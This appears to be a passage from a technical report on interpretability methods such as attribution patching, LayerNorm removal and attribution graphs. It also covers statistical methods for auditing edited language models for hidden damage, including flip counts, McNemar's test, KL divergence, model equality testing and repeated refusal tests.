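Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching by treating the output as if it changed linearly, and the estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between the two methods ($R^2=0.27$), although the fast estimates were useful for finding circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour.

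LayerNorm was a plausible source of the error. Without biases, replacing the final residual stream with its negative reverses the sign of every logit. But the gradient-based estimate of this change is zero, because normalization cancels any small change along the vector's own direction.

To test this suspicion, Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person receiving an object. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, contrary to their expectation. Averaged over layers, the edited model's error was 0.026 higher than the fine-tuned control's, a small difference given the standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

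Other parts of the network are also nonlinear. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. Lowering the logit of either token moves attention to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient is close to zero. The output changes only when both tokens are suppressed.

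Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. They approximate the error as

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ describes how the output curves as that activation changes. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the correction in five small steps reduced the error on the name task from 18.1 to 3.0 percent in GPT-2 and from 19.8 to 3.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. On factual recall in the Llama model, however, it reduced the error only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent.

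LayerNorm can still contribute to the problem. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) left the model unedited but treated several quantities as constants when calculating the gradient, including LayerNorm's divisors, the attention weights and part of each feed-forward activation function. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

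Edin and colleagues used a similar method and tested what each change to the gradient contributed. They scored each explanation by how much the model's prediction weakened when they removed the input tokens the explanation ranked highest. On BoolQ questions, letting the divisor vary again lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.36 in Llama 3.2 1B but raised it from 0.61 to 0.67 in Qwen2.5 3B.

These results may differ because the sources of error interact, so fixing LayerNorm alone achieves little while the others remain. Baroni and colleagues also obtained their negative result on one task, using the smallest GPT-2 model.

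### From the edited GPT-2 back to the original

Baroni and colleagues suggest using their edited models as proxies for the originals because the internals are similar, but they advise caution because the similarity isn't exact. Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings from the edited model would transfer to the original, though other interpretability techniques do transfer, which suggests that these findings might too.

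On the 480 prompts, attribution patching gave very similar results across the layers of the original, the fine-tuned control and the edited model. This suggests that information about the names matters at similar places in all three. But patching the whole residual stream can't show which attention heads move that information, so two models could give similar results while using different heads to move it between the same tokens.

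Some explanations don't transfer from the edited model to the original. Entropy neurons, which moderate a model's confidence, stop working in the edited GPT-2 Medium, so someone who studied only that model would miss what they do. Retraining accounts for part of this difference, since ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons considerably in the control. The first token's vector and attention sinks change too, so findings about them in the edited model can't be assumed to hold for the original. A finding about which head copies a name seems more likely to hold.

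Entropy neurons work mainly by changing the divisor, so direct logit attribution, which freezes it, misses almost all of their effect in the original model. This is also evidence against Heimersheim's broader conclusion that freezing the divisor "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Heimersheim drew that conclusion because GPT-2 adapts to a constant divisor fairly easily.

One could test directly whether an explanation transfers by identifying the heads responsible for a behaviour in the edited model and then disabling the same heads in the original. If it transfers, this should damage the behaviour much more than disabling random heads. Repeating the test in the fine-tuned control would show whether any mismatch comes from losing LayerNorm or from the retraining. Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues ran such a test.

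### Frozen parts in attribution graphs

Researchers have made more direct comparisons for attribution graphs, which map how a model reached one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. The method works as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, made of features that people can interpret more easily.
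2. Run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention weights and normalization divisors at the values they take.
3. Add constants that correct the substitute's remaining errors on that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output.

The simplified model then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. The constants guarantee this match, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

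Ameisen and colleagues compared the mechanisms of the simplified model and the original by disturbing both in the same way and measuring how later layers responded. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the sizes of the changes.

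The researchers suspect that the frozen divisors cause the wrong sizes. This makes sense, because a disturbance that lengthens the stream in the original model also increases the next divisor, which partly shrinks the disturbance again. Freezing the divisors removes this correction. For this comparison, the researchers froze attention in the original model too, so the measured error excludes any harm from freezing it.

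The graphs did better at predicting which features influence one another. Across 20 prompts, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing a feature from the original model. These tests are most informative about indirect effects, because when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph.

Freezing attention can also leave out the most important step. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original type of graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

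Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention logit multiplies a query by a key, so if each is a sum of features, the logit splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s = \Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i\cdot k_j$$

In the Sally example, features for the names of aunts and uncles contributed strongly. When the researchers suppressed these features on the key side of roughly 3 to 10 percent of heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

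When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to disrupt fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They think that when the model runs normally, later heads compensate for the disrupted ones. An experiment with frozen attention can therefore make a few heads look more decisive than they are. The method still treats normalization as linear, and in models with RoPE, the terms also depend on the distance between tokens.

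*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same kind of check to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. It removes individual features in the unmodified generator and compares the results with each graph's predictions, because a graph that is consistent with the simplified model can still be wrong about the original. The 86 graphs it checked came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

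## How can an edit be audited for hidden damage?

An audit compares an edited model with its original to find changes that average scores miss. The order of the steps matters, because a difference between the models means little until the auditor knows how much the original varies from one run to the next:

1. State what must not change.
2. Measure run-to-run noise in the unedited model.
3. Choose controls.
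4. Compare the models item by item.
5. Inspect the worst results.
6. Split the results by length and format.
7. Test calibration, and test refusals repeatedly.
8. Check the model's internals.

Much of the method for auditing an edit comes from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Both kinds of change require checking whether the changed model can replace the original, although quantization doesn't specifically target the non-semantic machinery.

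### What must not change

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability measures from distance measures. Capability measures, such as accuracy and perplexity, show how well a model performs. Distance measures show how far an edited model's behaviour has moved from the original's, for better or worse. An engineer who promises users the same model with a longer context needs both, because users may rely on behaviour that no benchmark scores.

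Suppose an engineer uses YaRN with a fixed factor of 4 to stretch a chat model's context from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. The engineer might require that the edited model still follow formatting rules, find facts anywhere in a 32,000-token text, refuse the same harmful requests and stay equally well calibrated. Each requirement needs a limit, such as a loss of at most two points on the instruction-following test IFEval. Setting the limits before testing makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards.

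### Run-to-run noise

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to the number of requests a server handles at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. The order matters because computers round the result of every addition. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

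Servers process requests from many users in batches. The batch size can change the order of additions in RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, which changes how the results are rounded. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

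That software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version in SGLang, a program for running language models.

Fixing the order of additions removes this noise, but the auditor still needs to know how large it was, because an edit that shifts the logits by a millionth can reverse a near-tie just as a new batch size can, and such a reversal isn't evidence of damage. So the auditor should also run the original model at several batch sizes and count how many results change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9 percent under changes that should have made no difference.

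Repeated runs don't capture all the uncertainty in a score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises when a model answers the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the prediction noise.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the method of comparison affects how small a difference between two models can be detected. If each model solves about half the problems, their scores normally have to differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

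### Controls

The right control depends on whether the edit involves training. Changing a run-time setting doesn't, so the main control is the original model, run again on the same hardware and software. An edit with recalibration also needs a copy of the model given the same training without the edit, like the one in the LayerNorm experiments.

Choi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two related models, the image model Qwen2.5-VL and a text-only version for long contexts, which serves as a training control. On IFEval, the text-only version scored exactly the same as the original, but the image model did not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the image model scored 9.8 points lower than the original and the text-only version 4.0 points lower. Part of the image model's loss on science questions may therefore come from further training in general rather than from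 training on images.

Comparing an edit with a random change of equal size, as in the earlier image-training experiment, tests whether size alone explains the damage. Felicio (2026) added random noise to weights for a similar purpose in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. For a given change in the model's probabilities, common compression methods moved the gap between the two leading tokens 0.92 to 1.01 times as much as random noise did. An edit to the machinery that moved this gap much more than noise did would deserve a closer look.

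The auditor also needs a control with known damage, to check that the test can detect it. For the stretched chat model, this could be the original model with every text cropped to its last 32,000 tokens. If a retrieval test doesn't show a loss in that control, a good result for the edited model is weak evidence that the edit did no damage.

### Comparing item by item

Each test item has four possible outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only the original passes, or only the edited model passes. An item whose outcome changes between the two models is a flip. Choi and colleagues published these counts for the 541 IFEval prompts, comparing image models with their text-only reference models:

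| Image model | Prompts lost | Prompts gained | Flipped | Net loss | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 43 | 33 | 14.0% | 1.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56 | 27 | 15.3% | 5.4% | 10.1 |
| InternVL3 | 96 | 48 | 26.6% | 8.9% | 16.0 |
| Molmo2-O | 126 | 25 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 67.6 |

InternVL3.5's net loss of ten prompts hides 76 flips. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether a net loss is larger than chance would explain. With $b$ prompts lost and $c$ gained, the statistic is

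$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The formula leaves out prompts that both models pass or both fail, because they don't favour either model. If the models were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

For InternVL3.5, the statistic is $10^2/76$, or 1.3, so the net loss could easily be chance. A fair coin would give at least 43 heads in 76 tosses about 15 percent of the time. For Qwen3-VL, the statistic is $29^2/83$, or 10.1, so the net loss is very unlikely to be chance. A fair coin would give at least 56 heads in 83 tosses only about 0.1 percent of the time.

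InternVL3.5 may still be damaged, because its counts are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 5. Some of the 76 flips may also be run-to-run noise, and measuring that noise would require a second run of the same model.

Comparing only the two overall scores discards information about how results changed on each prompt. For Qwen3-VL, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points if the scores are treated as independent, but 1.7 if they are compared prompt by prompt. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test to check only for losses. With enough items, this test could show that an accuracy drop of just 0.3 percent reflects real degradation.

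They also give a formula for the chance of detecting a true loss $\delta$ with $N$ items and a flip rate $p$:

$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/p}-1.645\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a flip rate of 14 percent, a test on the 541 IFEval prompts would detect a true loss of two points only about a third of the time. An engineer who sets a two-point limit would need about 2,200 prompts to detect a loss of that size four times out of five.

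To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, which almost halved the MMLU Pro benchmark while keeping most of the flips. This is reasonable for detecting a general decline in accuracy, but riskier for auditing edits to machinery, which can cause rare failures on items that the original model handles easily.

### Why do flips cancel out?

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 20 to 40 percent to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

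Random disturbance can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils because models usually assign lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, so the wrong answers change more easily. Quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits changed 13.2 percent of its wrong answers on MMLU but only 5.0 percent of its right ones. If the original model gets 60 percent of the questions right, the edit makes 3.0 percent of all answers wrong and changes another 5.3 percent that were already wrong. If a third of those 5.3 percent change to the correct option, 1.8 percent of all answers become right, and accuracy falls by only 1.2 points.

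Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough to judge a compressed model. In an 80-question conversation test, models with many flips also gave worse answers. Kübler and colleagues object that small accuracy losses are often statistically significant when tested properly, and that flips occur in unmodified models too. Both points are sound, because flips measure how much behaviour changed, while McNemar's test checks whether accuracy fell.

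Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put the two together. If $V$ is the number of flips and $f$ is the fraction that are improvements, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

InternVL3 and Molmo2-O show why both numbers matter. They had almost the same number of flips (144 and 151), but a third of InternVL3's flips were improvements, compared with a sixth of Molmo2-O's, so Molmo2-O's net loss was twice as large.

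### Comparing probabilities

An edit can also change a model's probabilities without changing its answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the edited model gives it $q(v)$, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Total variation is simpler to interpret, since it is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

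$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

In the three-token example from the start of the report, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 changed the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.06, and the total variation distance is 0.16.

Averaging these measures over a text shows more than comparing perplexities, because gains on some tokens can't cancel losses on others. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips ranked quantized models almost identically on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.98.

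Felicio measured how often the most probable token changed in 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. This rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.02 means about 2 percent of greedy token choices change. The conversion from KL divergence to this rate varied fourfold between models and texts.

Felicio's ratio doesn't apply to every edit to the machinery. In the temperature example, total variation is 0.16, but the most probable token stays the same. The ratio also won't apply to any other edit that mainly makes a model more or less confident, so the auditor should measure both total variation and changed tokens.

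A small KL divergence doesn't prove quality either. Nikolić and colleagues compared divergence with benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher divergence correlated with lower scores (−0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant, although divergence still tracked how many items flipped. KL divergence can therefore help identify badly damaged models, but not which of two good ones is better.

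Averages can also hide where the change occurred. In a 3-bit reasoning model, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the highest divergence at words such as "Wait" and "But", where the reasoning can change course, and the lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, show that the standard functions for KL divergence in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lose accuracy when two distributions nearly match, and sometimes return impossible negative values. Replacing the negative values with zero hides the error without fixing it. The researchers instead calculate the divergence directly from the two models' logits with a more stable formula.

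### Comparing models through their text alone

Users of a commercial service often can't see its probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from text alone whether two services provide the same model. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. The distance between the two services is

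$$D = M_{AA} + M_{BB} - 2M_{AB}$$

where $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$ are the average numbers of matches within each service, and $M_{AB}$ is the average between them. If answers from the same service match at 12 positions and answers from different services at 9, then $D=12+12-18=6$. To judge whether this is large, a program shuffles the answers between the two services many times and recalculates $D$. If fewer than 5 percent of shuffles give a value that high, the services probably differ.

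This test typically detected quantization or watermarking 77 percent of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial versions of Llama models differed from Meta's released weights. Some differed more than a completely different model would have.

The method suits edits to token choice because it compares whole distributions of answers. Gao and colleagues point out that a benchmark with greedy decoding checks only the most probable tokens. But their test compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one service answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" equally often, and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" equally often, every word is equally common at every position. The distance is then zero, although the answers mean opposite things.

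### The worst results

After comparing averages, the auditor should read the items whose loss increased most. This would catch a failure like the one in GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, which affected three texts in 10,000.

A test may also be too small to contain such a failure. If failures occur independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the rule of three:

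$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an edited model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. If a failure affects three texts in 10,000, a test on 1,000 texts would miss it 74 percent of the time. An auditor would need to test about 10,000 texts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A clean result on a million ordinary web pages is weak evidence that the edit is harmless on program code with unusual characters, so the auditor should also test rare characters, several languages and very short inputs.

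### Length and format

For the chat model with the extended context window, the auditor should report results separately for short questions, texts near the original limit and texts near the new one. Retrieval tests should place facts at several distances from the question. The auditor should score reasoning and retrieval tasks separately, because models tend to fail at them in different ways, as Wu and colleagues described.

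Auditors also need to read the outputs that fail format checks. Choi and colleagues read some of the IFEval prompts that image models no longer passed, and found a 1,200-word essay cut short and the required phrase "My answer is maybe" reduced to "My answer". Such failures matter when a program reads the output, but they don't show that the model has lost knowledge.

An audit can also mistake a change in how a model answers for a loss of knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues found that a Qwen model, even before quantization, often began to reason on MMLU when told to give only the letter of its answer. The scoring program then failed to find the answer, although the model generally knew it. If an edit caused this habit, the score would fall, and reading a sample of flipped answers would reveal the real cause.

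Testing many groups calls for a stricter threshold, as it did in the earlier comparison of 19 changes to the transformer. With ten groups, dividing the threshold by ten keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5 percent, but detecting a real loss then takes more items in each group.

### Calibration and repeated refusals

Accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence, so the auditor should also compare calibration error before and after the edit, preferably within separate kinds of input. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes this for comparing two ways of running the same weights. Detecting a small change in calibration takes many items, because in a group of 100 answers given at 90 percent confidence, the success rate has a standard error of 3 points.

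Refusals need repeated tests at the sampling settings users will have, because sampling one answer per prompt misses many of the lapses that Howard and colleagues found by sampling ten. The auditor can sample ten answers to each prompt from the original and edited models, record whether each model complies at least once, and compare the paired results with McNemar's test.

Sampling more answers per prompt can't replace testing more prompts. Ten answers to each of 30 harmful prompts aren't 300 independent trials, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. If the model complies in none of the 300 answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on its average compliance rate for those 30 prompts. But the upper bound on the share of all harmful prompts to which the model is vulnerable is about 10 percent, even if ten answers are always enough to expose a vulnerable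 prompt. The auditor should also test harmless requests, since an edit may cause the model to refuse them by mistake.

### Internal checks

Internal measurements come last because they help explain damage but can't establish whether it matters. They can take little compute. Choi and colleagues report that measuring Sink Strength takes about eight seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the RoPE Profiler described earlier needs no runs beyond an ordinary benchmark.

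If a measurement changes after an edit, the auditor has reason to test related behaviour more thoroughly. For example, if an attention head that used to attend to the previous token now spreads its attention over several tokens, the auditor can add tests of word order and exact copying. But the edited model may still do the same job in another way, and its behaviour may be abnormal even when its attention looks normal.

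### What can't an audit establish?

An audit can't show that a model has no hidden damage, because nobody can test a behaviour they haven't thought of. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, since it needs a definition of failure and a sample of relevant inputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to check unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and it similarly warns that a service that passes has matched the official model only on the samples tested.

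Testing edits separately can't establish that they are safe together, as the normalization scales in Qwen3-VL-8B showed. Five edits form 26 combinations of two or more. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so the auditor should at least test the exact combination that users will get, and test again whenever it changes.

Comparing an edited model with the original can't establish whether the original worked well. The edited model may pass the audit while repeating the original's mistaken refusals and factual errors.

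### Which tests reveal which damage?

The edits below come from the earlier sections. In each case, a reasonable test would miss or understate the damage:

| Edit | Damage found | A test that shows it | A test that misses or understates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing RoPE without training | Failure to retrieve distant facts | Facts hidden at several distances | Perplexity |
| Slowing RoPE by a fixed factor | Lower scores on short texts | Benchmarks within the original length | Perplexity at the new length |
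| Removing RoPE, with brief recalibration | Loss of some benchmark accuracy | Score above guessing | Share of the raw score regained |
| Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL | Enormous losses on a few texts | Largest losses on unfiltered text | Average loss on filtered text |
| Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Average loss |
| Levelling the largest normalization scales | Much worse instruction following | IFEval with all three sets levelled | IFEval with one set levelled at a time |
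| Adapting batch normalization with Tent | Accuracy no better than chance | One picture at a time | Large batches with varied classes |
| Doubling attention temperature in a regression model | Errors about 20 times larger on familiar lines | Error on familiar lines | Error on lines with much larger coefficients |
| Raising sampling temperature to 2 | Answers to requests the model normally refuses | Ten draws per refused prompt | Greedy decoding |
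| Adding a Gumbel watermark | Shifts in refusals and unsafe answers | Refusal tests with the deployed key | Token probabilities averaged over all keys |
| Freezing LayerNorm's divisor for analysis | Estimates of each head's effect off by about half | Removing each head and recalculating the divisor | Checking that the contributions add up to the logit |
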